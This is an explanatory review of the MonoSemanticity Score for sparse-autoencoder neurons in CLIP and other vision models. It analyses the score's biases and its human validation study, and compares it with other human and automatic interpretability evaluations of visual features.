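The expression inside the bars is the neuron's average embedding, to which each image contributes in proportion to its activation. MS is approximately the squared length of this average. If the neuron responds to images whose embeddings point the same way, they add up to a long arrow. If the embeddings point in many directions, they mostly cancel and leave a short one. (The formula is only approximate because it also pairs each image with itself, which matters when few images are active. It also offers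 a quick way to compute MS without going through a billion pairs.)

If a neuron is active on nearly every image and doesn't activate much more strongly on some kinds of image than others, its average embedding is close to the plain average of all the embeddings, and its score is close to the average similarity of all pairs of images.

CLIP's raw neurons fit this description. Each has a non-zero value for practically every image, and min-max normalisation sets only the image with the lowest value to zero. Their scores are nearly identical, at about 0.0135 in all five places that Pach and colleagues examined. A score this close to zero is plausible for the average similarity of random pairs of ImageNet images under DINOv2, since only about one pair in a thousand comes from the same class.

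Changing the reference encoder gives stronger evidence that the averages for raw neurons come almost entirely from that encoder and the image set. With a small version of CLIP in place of DINOv2, the averages for the same raw neurons rise to between 0.481 and 0.484. Pach and colleagues also used this small CLIP to score the raw neurons of SigLIP, a later vision-language model from Google, and got averages between 0.480 and 0.482. Switching the reference encoder therefore changed the averages much more than switching the model being scored.

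Filus and Pokuciński directly measured the average similarity between pairs of images in a smaller collection of ImageNet photographs. The average was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2, another vision-language model, and 0.07 for DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2. Their figure for CLIP is close to the 0.48 that raw neurons score when CLIP is the reference encoder. An MS of 0.5 is therefore ordinary with CLIP but high with DINOv2.

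### What a low score leaves open

We can therefore infer very little about a raw neuron's top-activating images from its low score. For example, a raw neuron might have a normalised activation of 1 on all 50 koalas, 0 on one other image and 0.4 on the rest. Any two koalas might have a similarity of 0.9, while all other pairs average 0.0135. Anyone who looked at this neuron's top 50 images would see only koalas and call it a koala neuron.

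The koalas form 1,225 pairs with a weight of 1 each. The other pairs have lower weights, but there are so many that their weights total about 200 million. The neuron's MS is 0.0135, the same to four decimal places as that of a neuron with no preference for koalas. Subtracting 0.4 from each activation and setting the one negative result to zero, much as an SAE's encoder does with its bias and threshold, raises MS to 0.9, even though the top 50 images are still the same koalas.

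CLIP's actual neurons may be nothing like this. The one that Pach and colleagues illustrate does have mixed top images, but we can tell only from the pictures, because its score would have been about the same if those images had been similar. Some of the gap they find between raw neurons and SAE neurons, possibly a large part, arises because SAE neurons are zero on most images. A fairer baseline would threshold each raw neuron so that it was active on about as many images as a typical SAE neuron, and then compute MS.

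To score high, then, a neuron needs top images that look alike (coherence), and it also needs to be inactive on nearly everything else (selectivity). Let f be the share of a neuron's total activation that falls on images of a single concept. Pairs in which both images show the concept then have a share f² of the total weight. If these pairs have a similarity of 0.8 and the rest average 0.0135,

MS ≈ 0.8f² + 0.0135(1 − f²)

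| Share of activation on the concept | MS |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.65 |
| 70% | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.21 |
| 10% | 0.02 |

The score falls quickly because f is squared. Suppose a neuron divides its activation equally between two unrelated concepts, such as parrots and rulers, each with a similarity of 0.8 among its own images. Only half of the weight falls on pairs from the same concept, so the neuron scores about 0.41. A neuron with 70% of its activation on parrots and the rest spread thinly over thousands of unrelated pictures gets nearly the same score. The top 16 images of this second neuron could all be parrots, while those of the first would probably be a mixture. People who saw only those images, as the participants in Pach and colleagues' user study did, would judge the two neurons very differently.

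There is still a good argument for counting weak activations. If someone labels a neuron "parrot" after looking at its top images, but 30% of its activation falls on other things, the label will often be wrong about why the neuron is active. On this view, the top images make the neuron look more monosemantic than it is, and MS corrects for that. But a single score can't show whether a neuron has a second meaning or just a lot of background activity, which a researcher would want to know.

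### Neurons that are active on very few images

The score can also be too high when a neuron is active on few images. With K = 20 and 65,536 neurons, the average SAE neuron is active on only about 15 of the 50,000 validation images. If a neuron is active on exactly two, its MS is the similarity of that pair. Two near-identical photographs would give it a score of about 1.00, even if it would respond to very different images in a larger collection.

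Pach and colleagues trained ten SAEs on CLIP with an expansion factor of 64, one of each type in each of the five places, and the best neuron in each SAE scored 1.00. The neuron they show with close-up pictures of koalas scored 0.9. Since different photographs of the same animal don't reach 1.00, the perfect scores probably come from duplicate or near-duplicate images rather than exceptionally clear concepts. After layer 11, the best Matryoshka neuron scored 1.00 at an expansion factor of 8 but only 0.89 at 16, a difference that looks like chance in a single neuron. The highest score in a layer is therefore an unreliable summary of that layer.

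A neuron that is active on only one image has no score, because every pair of images has zero weight and the formula becomes 0/0. In their released code, Pach and colleagues count neurons active on one image or none as dead and leave them out of the average. The average score of a wide SAE thus covers only neurons active on at least two of the images used for scoring.

MS can be negative because cosine similarities can be negative. With DINOv2 as the reference encoder, the lowest score Pach and colleagues report for CLIP is −0.14, in an SAE with an expansion factor of 64. Only neurons that are active on a few images can have strongly negative scores. The squared length in the approximation above can't be negative, so a score can fall below zero only through the correction for pairing each image with itself, and this correction is tiny when the neuron is active on many images. For a neuron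 that is equally active on k images, the lowest possible score is −1/(k − 1).

| Number of equally active images | Lowest possible MS |
|---|---|
| 2 | −1.00 |
| 3 | −0.50 |
| 10 | −0.11 |
| 100 | −0.01 |

A neuron with a score of −0.14 must therefore have most of its weight on about eight images or fewer, and those images must be even less similar in DINOv2's embeddings than random pictures are. The neuron may well be meaningless, or it may respond to something that DINOv2's embeddings hardly reflect. Eight images are too few to tell which.

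The choice of images can similarly distort the score. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to X-ray scans, but the image set contains none. A few unrelated photographs might still activate it weakly. Because only the relative sizes of the activations matter, these photographs would determine the score, and a neuron with a clear concept would appear polysemantic.

### Broad concepts

If a neuron is equally active on every image of one concept and inactive on all others, its MS is the average similarity between two images of that concept. This works well for "koala". But "animal" covers about 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a random pair might be a koala and a goldfish, and "striped" would group zebras with shirts and pedestrian crossings. People can immediately name both concepts, and a neuron that responded to exactly one of them would be monosemantic in the ordinary sense, but its MS would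 be low. Some interpretability researchers call such neurons "multifaceted" to distinguish them from "polysemantic" neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, but MS does not separate the two.

Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on iNaturalist, with groups of neurons matched in size to the levels of the biological taxonomy. The average MS rose steadily from 0.06 for the three neurons in the first group to 0.24 for those in the last, and the highest score rose from 0.11 to 0.76. Pach and colleagues reasonably take this as confirmation that the last group contains the most specialised neurons. But the lower scores don't show that the early neurons are more polysemantic. A neuron that was active on all plants and nothing else would belong in an early group, and it would score low because an oak and an orchid look different.

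An SAE can therefore get a higher average MS from narrower neurons, even if they are no clearer. Replacing one "dog" neuron with a neuron for each breed would raise the average, because two spaniels look more alike than a spaniel and a greyhound. Merging "red" and "triangle" into a single "red triangle" neuron would also raise it. Matryoshka SAEs are meant to prevent these kinds of splitting and merging.

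## How was the score tested against human judgement?

Pach and colleagues tested MS on 1,000 pairs of neurons. For each pair, they showed people the top-activating images of both neurons side by side and asked, in effect, which neuron was more monosemantic. The alignment rate is the share of pairs on which people chose the neuron with the higher MS. Random guessing would give about 50%.

### What people saw

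Each question showed two grids, one for each neuron, with the 16 images that activated that neuron most. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, were asked "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" They had to choose set A or set B, guessing if they saw no difference. Three workers answered each question, and the majority answer was used.

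71 people gave about 3,000 answers, with a median of 24 each and a maximum of 205. They were paid $0.02 per answer, or about $60 in total. Someone who spent ten seconds on each answer would have earned $7.20 an hour, so annotators had an incentive to work quickly. A quick look at the 32 pictures is probably enough to tell koalas from a jumble, but annotators had little reason to search for a less obvious common theme.

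The neurons came from four sources: CLIP's last layer, a BatchTopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE trained on that layer, and a BatchTopK SAE trained on the last layer of SigLIP. Each SAE had an expansion factor of 4 and K = 20. Pach and colleagues selected neurons at random but balanced the pairs so that large differences in MS were nearly as common as small ones.

The grids shown to annotators came from ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, while MS is computed on the 50,000 validation images. In a CLIP SAE of this size (3,072 neurons), the average neuron is active on about 8,300 training images, and the annotators saw 16 of them, or about one in 500. MS uses every validation image that activates the neuron, about 325 on average. This makes the study a harder test than if MS had been computed on the same 16 images. Agreement between people and MS also suggests that neurons with similar-looking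 top images tend to be fairly consistent at lower activations.

### Agreement by difference in score

People agreed with MS much more often when the two neurons' scores were far apart. The table groups the pairs by the difference in MS, with DINOv2 as the reference encoder. The last column covers the same pairs but uses a small version of CLIP instead to decide which neuron has the higher score.

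| Difference in MS (DINOv2) | Pairs | Alignment rate, DINOv2 | Alignment rate, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 126 | 56% | 60% |
| 0.1–0.2 | 134 | 66% | 66% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 116 | 71% | 74% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 125 | 81% | 82% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 116 | 85% | 87% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 114 | 93% | 87% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 122 | 94% | 94% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 84 | 96% | 96% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 63 | 100% | 100% |

With 126 pairs, a rate of 56% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 65%, so it could be chance. When the scores differed by more than 0.5, people chose the higher-scoring neuron in about 95% of 383 pairs. The other 19 or so would be worth checking individually, since each is either an annotator mistake or a case where MS is badly wrong about the images people saw.

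The perfect result in the last row is less impressive because the comparisons are easy. MS rarely falls much below zero, so two neurons can differ by more than 0.8 only if one scores about 0.8 or higher and the other scores close to zero. People then only have to tell a grid of nearly identical objects from a grid of unrelated ones. Few neurons in these SAEs score that high, so the same ones may well appear in several of the 63 pairs, in which case the pairs are not fully independent.

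Pach and colleagues also grouped the pairs by the difference in CLIP-based MS. This grouping covers 999 of the 1,000 pairs.

| Difference in MS (CLIP) | Pairs | Alignment rate, CLIP | Alignment rate, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 231 | 55% | 53% |
| 0.1–0.2 | 224 | 81% | 77% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 215 | 93% | 92% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 197 | 96% | 96% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 132 | 93% | 93% |

In this table, pairs whose scores differ by 0.2 to 0.3 show 93% agreement, against 71% in the first table. But the same differences in monosemanticity are compressed into a shorter range when CLIP is the reference encoder, so the higher agreement doesn't make CLIP a better choice. In the two CLIP SAEs used in the study, scores run from 0.31 to 0.89 with CLIP as the reference encoder and from −0.03 to 0.89 with DINOv2. Across all pairs, the alignment rate is about 81% for DINOv2 and 81% to 82% for CLIP, depending on which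 table's rounded figures one uses. The human answers therefore give no clear reason to prefer either encoder, even though the two produce very different absolute scores.

### The overall rate

Pach and colleagues report an overall alignment rate of 82.8% in the NeurIPS version of the paper. An earlier preprint gives 79.0% in its main text, with rates rising from 55.7% for the smallest differences to 93.5% for the largest. But the table in the preprint's appendix, which is the source of the pair counts above, shows 100% for the largest differences. The final version's range of 56.6% to 100% fits that table much better, so the 79.0% is probably left over from an earlier analysis.

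Pach and colleagues calculated the 82.8% by averaging over evenly spread differences between two neurons' scores, which assumes that a difference of 0.85 is as common as one of 0.05. This is reasonable for summarising a balanced study, but it does not describe the neurons of a typical SAE. In the two CLIP SAEs that supplied neurons for the study, MS averaged 0.19 and 0.23, with standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.19, so two neurons drawn at random from such an SAE will usually have fairly similar scores.

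We can estimate how often people would agree with MS on random pairs if we assume that the scores follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2, which has many low values and a long tail of high ones. This is plausible because the scores' mean and standard deviation are nearly equal, and in an exponential distribution they are exactly equal. The size of the difference between two random scores then follows the same distribution. Multiplying the share of pairs in each interval by the alignment rate from the first table, and adding up the results, gives an estimated agreement of about 68%.

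| Difference in MS | If evenly spread | In the study | Random SAE pairs (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 | 11% | 13% | 39% |
| 0.1–0.3 | 22% | 25% | 38% |
| 0.3–0.5 | 22% | 24% | 14% |
| Over 0.5 | 44% | 38% | 8% |
| **Overall alignment rate** | **82.8%** | **about 81%** | **about 68%** |

The estimate is rough, but it doesn't depend much on the shape of the distribution, since a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.18 also gives about 68%. The estimate assumes that random pairs are as easy to judge as the study's pairs with the same difference in score.

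So there is good evidence for using MS to pick out an SAE's clearest neurons, but much weaker evidence for using it to rank two ordinary ones. Comparing SAEs is harder. The Matryoshka SAE's average MS is only 0.04 higher than the BatchTopK SAE's, and when two neurons' scores were that close, people's choices were barely distinguishable from guessing. The difference in average MS may still be real, because an average over 3,072 neurons is far less noisy than a single pair. But the published alignment rates don't show whether people would also find the Matryoshka neurons clearer as a group.

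The study also covers only the last layer of each model. After layer 11 of CLIP, neurons in a BatchTopK SAE with the same expansion factor have an average MS of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.06, so most random pairs of these neurons would differ by less than 0.1. Even if the agreement rates from the last layer applied here, people would agree with MS on fewer than 60% of such pairs. The rates might not apply, because neurons from the middle of the network may respond to textures or layouts that are harder to see in a grid of whole photographs.

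### Did the annotators agree with each other?

An alignment rate near 50% may mean that the annotators disagreed among themselves because the two grids looked equally coherent, in which case no score could do much better. It may also mean that all three agreed the lower-scoring neuron was clearer, in which case MS does not capture something that people can see.

The individual answers would distinguish these cases, but Pach and colleagues report only majority votes. They give no measure of agreement between annotators and mention no attention checks or screening of workers. A majority vote can also be more consistent than the individual annotators. If each annotator independently had a 72% chance of choosing the higher-scoring neuron in every pair, the majority would choose it 81% of the time, which is the pooled rate in the study.

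The majority chose the higher-scoring neuron in all 63 of the easiest pairs. This serves as an informal attention check, and it rules out widespread random clicking but not a moderate amount. If a fifth of all answers were random clicks and the rest were correct, each annotator would be wrong one time in ten. The majority of three would be wrong in fewer than 3% of pairs, and would get all 63 right about one time in six. Random clicks would change the majority answer more often on harder pairs, where the other two annotators are more likely to split. Some of the disagreement with MS in the middle of the table may therefore come from careless answers, which would make the score look worse than it is.

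By contrast, *CBM-Bench* (2026), which evaluates concept bottleneck models, reports agreement between annotators. Its 45 participants judged how polysemantic 60 concepts were, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.698, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two automatic metrics had rank correlations of 0.51 and 0.18 with the human judgements. Because the participants agreed fairly well, their disagreements probably don't account for most of the mismatch between the metrics and the human judgements. Making the same argument about MS would require the individual answers people gave when it was tested.

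### Using the study as a benchmark

Pach and colleagues expected others to improve on MS, and released the study's data so that new scores could be tested on the same pairs. Their code repository lists three files:

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| pairs.csv | The 1,000 pairs of neurons, the majority's choice for each, and both neurons' MS with DINOv2 and with CLIP |
| top16_images.csv | The 16 training images that people saw for each neuron |
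| activations.csv | Each neuron's activation on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images |

To test a new score, a researcher would go through these steps:

1. Look up the activations of both neurons in each pair. If the score also depends on how similar images are, compute embeddings of the validation images with a suitable encoder. ImageNet itself is a separate download.
2. Calculate the new score for both neurons and note which is higher.
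3. Compare this with the majority's choice, and count the matches.
4. Repeat the count within each interval of the difference in DINOv2-based MS, as in the first table above.

Using the same intervals for every score is important in step 4. If researchers grouped pairs by differences in their own score, they could get much higher rates in each interval just because that score had a narrower range, as happens with CLIP.

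The new score and MS should also be compared pair by pair, because the same overall improvement can be fairly convincing or quite weak depending on how often the two scores disagree. Suppose the new score matches the human choice on 830 pairs and MS matches it on 806. The gap of 24 comes entirely from pairs on which the two scores favour different neurons. If there are 100 such pairs, the new score is right on 62 and MS on 38. Were the scores equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. If there are 300 such pairs, the split is 162 to 138, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 17% of the time.

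A useful first score to compare with MS would be the plain average similarity of the 16 images in each grid. Pach and colleagues had good reasons to weight images by activation instead of using a fixed number of them, but the annotators saw exactly 16. If the plain average matched the annotators' choices as well as MS does, the agreement would support DINOv2's measure of similarity but provide little evidence for the weighting.

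Repeating the analysis without CLIP's raw neurons would also help. They are easy to spot in the activations file because they are almost never exactly zero. All of them have an MS of about 0.01, so when a raw neuron is paired with a high-scoring SAE neuron, the difference in MS is large. A crude score that only checked whether a neuron was inactive on most images would get many of these pairs right. The alignment rate on pairs of SAE neurons is more relevant to someone choosing between two SAE neurons.

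Some scores, such as those based on patches or on images from outside ImageNet, cannot be computed from these files without running the models again. Pach and colleagues have released their trained SAEs for this purpose.

Comparing a new score only with MS is a poor substitute for comparing it with the human choices. Filus and Pokuciński compared their own score with MS and with the variance of the embeddings of the images that activate a neuron. A strong correlation with MS shows that the two scores measure related things, but not which is closer to human judgement when they disagree about a neuron. A new score with all the same mistakes as MS would correlate with it perfectly.

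### Similarity and meaning

People judged which set of images looked more alike, and MS measures nearly the same thing by averaging image similarities. High agreement is therefore good evidence that DINOv2's embeddings capture roughly what people mean by "similar" when they compare such sets. It is less direct evidence about whether a neuron represents a concept that people recognise. Pach and colleagues describe the result both as agreement with human perception of similarity and as agreement with human interpretation of monosemanticity, but the first description fits the task better.

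The difference matters for broad concepts, which get a lower MS than narrow ones. Given a neuron for all animals and one for spaniels, most people would also say that the spaniel pictures look more similar, so the pair would count as a success for MS even though neither neuron is polysemantic. The benchmark therefore can't detect MS's bias towards narrow concepts, because the question leads people to favour them too. A score that correctly rated both neurons as fully monosemantic would produce a tie, and would lose points whenever the tie was broken in favour of the animal neuron.

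The wording makes such cases harder to interpret because it combines two questions. Pictures of a zebra, a striped shirt and a pedestrian crossing are "focused on the same thing" in the sense that all have stripes, but they don't look very similar overall. Two annotators could both follow the instructions and still give opposite answers if one put more weight on the shared focus and the other on overall similarity.

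A choice between two neurons also doesn't show whether either one is monosemantic. If people prefer a neuron with an MS of 0.6 to one with 0.2, both may be monosemantic, or neither. The study supports using MS to rank neurons whose scores are far apart, but it gives no threshold above which people would call a neuron monosemantic. To find one, researchers would need to ask people about one neuron at a time and let them answer that the images have nothing in common.

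*Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) applied MS to a 50-neuron SAE for a recommender system and found scores between about 0.075 and 0.201. It similarly concludes that MS measures how close together the items that activate a neuron are in the embedding space, and that the clarity of the neuron's label is a separate property. It reports that a language model can give a neuron a clear and consistent label even when the neuron scores low on MS because those items are spread widely.

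Pach and colleagues' annotators did not have to name a neuron's concept, point to it in a picture, or predict whether a new image would activate the neuron. Someone can see that 16 photographs of birds on branches look alike without knowing whether the neuron responds to the bird, the branch or the blurred green background. All three would produce much the same grid of photographs, and only further images, such as a parrot indoors or an empty branch, would show which one activates the neuron.

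## How else have people been asked to judge visual features?

Pach and colleagues asked people which of two grids of images looked more alike. In an older line of experiments, participants study images that strongly activate a neuron, then predict which of two new images also does. A correct choice suggests that they have found a pattern that holds beyond the examples. The grid comparison doesn't test this. Most of the prediction experiments used the models' own neurons, not SAE neurons. In 2026, one of the groups running them showed that people can beat chance without seeing any useful examples of what activates the neuron.

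### Choosing between two new images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, designed the task to test feature visualizations. These are synthetic images that an algorithm adjusts until they activate a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. They used GoogLeNet, an older image classifier. Each channel in one of its layers gives a value for every position in the picture. The researchers averaged these values into one number per picture, so a channel can count as a raw neuron here.

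Each question showed nine images that activated the neuron strongly and nine that activated it weakly, on opposite sides of the screen. Two new photographs appeared between them, one strongly activating and one weakly activating, and participants chose the one they thought activated the neuron strongly. For people who knew nothing about neural networks, the researchers described the strongly activating images as a computer program's favourites.

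Ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time when the examples were photographs and 82% of the time when they were synthetic images. Without examples, their accuracy was close to 50%. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a simple baseline. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than laypeople, but the number and kind of examples mattered. Accuracy was 73% with a single strongly activating photograph and 91% with nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones. Three participants stressed that the weakly activating images were important to their decisions, so some of the success came from seeing what the neuron does *not* respond to.

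In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave the same task to more than 1,900 workers on Mechanical Turk. They tested 767 neurons from nine models, including two CLIP image encoders, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. About 76,000 of the more than 130,000 responses passed all quality checks. With photographs as examples, accuracy was around 80% for every model, and none of the newer models beat GoogLeNet. Larger models and larger training sets did not produce clearer neurons. In the two CLIP models, neurons in later layers were easier to understand than those in early layers, a pattern that was weak or absent in most of the others.

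These questions were as easy as possible because the two new images came from the extremes of the neuron's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models with less extreme images, and accuracy dropped sharply even when the correct image came from the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations. The neurons that people understood best at the extremes were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder versions. This supports Pach and colleagues' decision to include weaker activations in MS, since a neuron's top images can be a poor guide to how it responds to other images.

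The harder versions don't transfer directly to SAEs. In an SAE with 12,288 neurons and K = 20, the average neuron is active on about 0.16% of images, so an image at its 99th percentile doesn't activate it at all. Researchers would have to sample from the images that activate the neuron.

### Replacing the participants with a similarity measure

The 2023 study estimated that testing GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 neurons with people would cost about $25,000. Its data were meant to help others automate such tests. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) tried LPIPS, an image similarity measure based on an older network, and found it agreed with people for the early layers of a ResNet-50. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) used DreamSim, a newer measure fine-tuned on human judgements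 of image similarity.

Their program answers the same questions as the participants. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the strongly and weakly activating examples, and q⁺ and q⁻ the two new images. The program computes s(q, E), the average similarity between a new image and a set of examples. With the terms of the published formula rearranged, it then adds two quantities:

P = s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁺)

N = s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻)

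P is high if the correct image matches the strongly activating examples better than the wrong image does. N is high if the wrong image matches the weakly activating examples better. A sigmoid function turns P + N into a probability of choosing correctly, which is above 50% whenever the sum is positive. The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) is the average of this probability over 20 questions about the same neuron.

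MIS had a correlation of 0.98 with human accuracy across models and 0.80 across individual neurons. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that noise in the human answers would limit the correlation for individual neurons to about 0.82. They also tested the score on neurons that nobody had yet judged, picking the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. When 236 people took the test on these neurons, the correlation was 0.85. A similar study would be useful for MS, because it would test whether people agree with the score on the neurons it scores highest and lowest.

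The choice of similarity measure made little difference to the ranking of whole models, but for individual neurons the correlation was only 0.50 with LPIPS and 0.70 with DISTS, another older measure. Pach and colleagues' benchmark gave no clear reason to prefer DINOv2 to a small CLIP model as the reference encoder, though both are modern. A weaker encoder might still give sensible averages for a whole SAE while ranking its neurons badly.

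Because they had no participants to pay, Zimmermann and colleagues could score more than 70 million neurons in 835 models. Models that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. In a first exploration of SAEs, they found no systematic difference between a layer's original neurons and those of two SAE variants.

This is surprising given the large gains that Pach and colleagues found with MS, but the two scores measure different things. MIS uses only images from the ends of a neuron's range, whereas MS is also higher for neurons that are inactive on most images. The forced choice may also favour raw neurons. A raw neuron's lowest values may all come from one kind of picture, which would make N informative. An SAE neuron is at zero on nearly all images, so its "least activating" images are an arbitrary selection with no common pattern.

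### Raw neurons against learned directions

People did find learned directions clearer in a direct comparison. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) recruited 481 people for three forced-choice experiments on ResNet-50 and VGG16, another older image classifier. They found the directions with non-negative matrix factorization, which, like an SAE, rewrites each activation vector as a sum of learned directions, but allows no negative numbers in the directions or their strengths.

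They began with 80 raw neurons from each model. For each one, they took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten directions from the layer's activations on those images, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Different participants then saw either the raw neuron or its matching direction.

| Model and task | Raw neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
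| ResNet-50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The advantage of learned directions over raw neurons was larger in deeper layers. People found ResNet-50 more interpretable than VGG16 when they judged learned directions, but about equally interpretable when they judged raw neurons.

The gain of 4 to 9 points is over raw neurons that are a harder baseline than CLIP's. They come from layers followed by ReLU, so they have the privileged basis that a vision transformer's residual stream lacks. The result supports SAEs only indirectly, because a direction learned from the images that most activate one neuron may differ from those in an SAE trained on a whole layer. Colin and colleagues list full-layer dictionaries as future work.

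The "matched categories" in the table were meant to stop participants from answering correctly without identifying the pattern. In one question, for example, the weakly activating examples made it easy to see that the pattern had nothing to do with monkeys, so participants could rule out the new image with a monkey in it and choose the other. Colin and colleagues therefore looked for weakly activating images from the same ImageNet classes as the strongly activating ones, using broader categories where necessary. After reviewing the resulting questions, they judged this only partly successful.

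### How well people do without useful examples

*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, by Colin and colleagues, measured how well people score when they use the shortcut. The researchers reused questions from the 2023 study of nine models but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the neuron's range, ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000. These images reveal little or nothing about what the neuron responds to, so people who relied on them should have scored 50%. The 62 participants tested on ResNet-50 got 60.0% right, and the 46 tested on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, got 53.6% right.

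Both results are significantly above 50%, and the difference between them complicates comparisons between models. The 2023 study ranked ResNet-50 ahead of ViT-B/32, but Colin and colleagues conclude that subtracting each model's own baseline reverses the ranking. That conclusion depends on the method of correction. A model with a higher baseline has less room to improve, which can be accounted for by dividing the gain by the distance from the baseline to 100%.

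| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with useful examples | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Gain from useful examples | 23 points | 26 points |
| Gain as a share of the possible gain | 58% | 57% |

In the last row, the models are nearly tied. The control experiment shows that raw accuracies can't be compared across models, but not which of these two has the clearer neurons.

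The automatic score has the same weakness. If the strongly activating examples are uninformative, P is about zero, but a positive N can still raise the probability above 50%. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel describe ruling out an image because it resembles the weakly activating examples as one of two possible strategies for the task. Elimination can raise both MIS and human accuracy, so the high correlation between them doesn't show that either measures understanding.

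### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that have no wrong image to eliminate. In both, participants see a synthetic image that activates an SAE neuron, nine of the photographs that activate it most, and a heatmap for each photograph showing where the neuron responds. The heatmaps come from a method called RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the neuron's activation changes.

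In the localizability task, participants click where they expect the neuron to respond in a new image, and the score depends on the heatmap's value at that spot. Let p be the share of the image's pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and m the share with a lower value than the heatmap's average. The score is then

s = 0.5 × p / m, if p is less than m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

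A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, and a click on the pixel with the highest value scores 1. The table shows the scores for a neuron with a concentrated response, where the average is higher than the values of 80% of pixels, and for a neuron with a diffuse response, where the average is higher than the values of half the pixels.

| Clicked pixel is higher than | Concentrated (m = 0.8) | Diffuse (m = 0.5) |
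|---|---|---|
| 40% of pixels | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 80% of pixels | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 90% of pixels | 0.75 | 0.90 |

A random click scores 0.75 − m/2 on average, which is 0.5 for the diffuse neuron but only 0.35 for the concentrated one, so the scoring is harsher on neurons with concentrated responses. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, which is too high for these neurons.

Real participants also don't click at random. Colin and colleagues selected neurons that were important for recognising what was in an image, so clicking on the main object would often be a good guess, even for someone who didn't understand the neuron. They report no control for this similar to the one they ran for the forced-choice task, which would involve showing people uninformative examples and measuring how well they still clicked.

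In the semanticity task, participants describe the neuron in words and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues score the descriptions in two ways. Plausibility is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the description and of small crops around the peak response in each of the nine photographs. Descriptions paired with the wrong neuron's images average 0.19. Agreement is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same neuron, measured with a sentence-embedding model. A neuron that everyone misunderstands in the same way would have high agreement but low plausibility.

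### Results for six models

Colin and colleagues applied both tasks to six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and ViT-B, are supervised models, which learned from labelled images. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, are foundation models, trained without category labels for use in many tasks. All six are the same size except ViT-S, which is smaller.

For each model, the researchers trained a TopK SAE on the patch tokens of the final layer or the one before it, with K = 38 and an expansion factor of 10. They then chose 559 ImageNet images from different categories and, for each image, selected the three SAE neurons that mattered most to its classification. Some neurons were selected for more than one image, so the number of different neurons ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B. The researchers recruited roughly 440 people, and the 377 who passed the quality checks gave about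 13,400 responses.

The table shows the median scores, with localizability multiplied by 100, and the average confidence.

| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
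| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models score below ViT-B on localizability, plausibility and agreement. CLIP has the highest localizability and plausibility of the four, while SigLIP, which was also trained on images and captions, is near the bottom on both. So training with captions does not alone explain the difference.

The size of ViT-B's lead depends on what counts as the correct place to click. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks using heatmaps from another method, HSIC, ViT-B fell to 73.8, with DINOv3 at 72.4 and CLIP at 72.2. The lead over CLIP shrank from about 6 points to less than 2, and ViT-S dropped below both CLIP and DINOv3. DINOv2 and SigLIP remained well behind, at 64.9 and 57.8. There is good evidence that people find those two harder to interpret than ViT-B, but the localizability gap for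 CLIP and DINOv3 could largely be due to the choice of heatmap method.

Plausibility has a similar problem because a model judges the descriptions. With six other vision-language models as judges, the supervised models always came first and SigLIP last. But CLIP scored only slightly above DINOv2 and DINOv3 when other versions of CLIP were the judge, and well below them when BLIP was.

Only one supervised model, ViT-B, matches the foundation models in size, so the general claim about supervised and foundation models depends on it. ViT-B may also have had an advantage in this test, because the researchers selected neurons for their importance in classifying ImageNet photographs, and training on category labels encourages a model to develop features suited to that task. The gap might be smaller on other images, with neurons chosen for other tasks.

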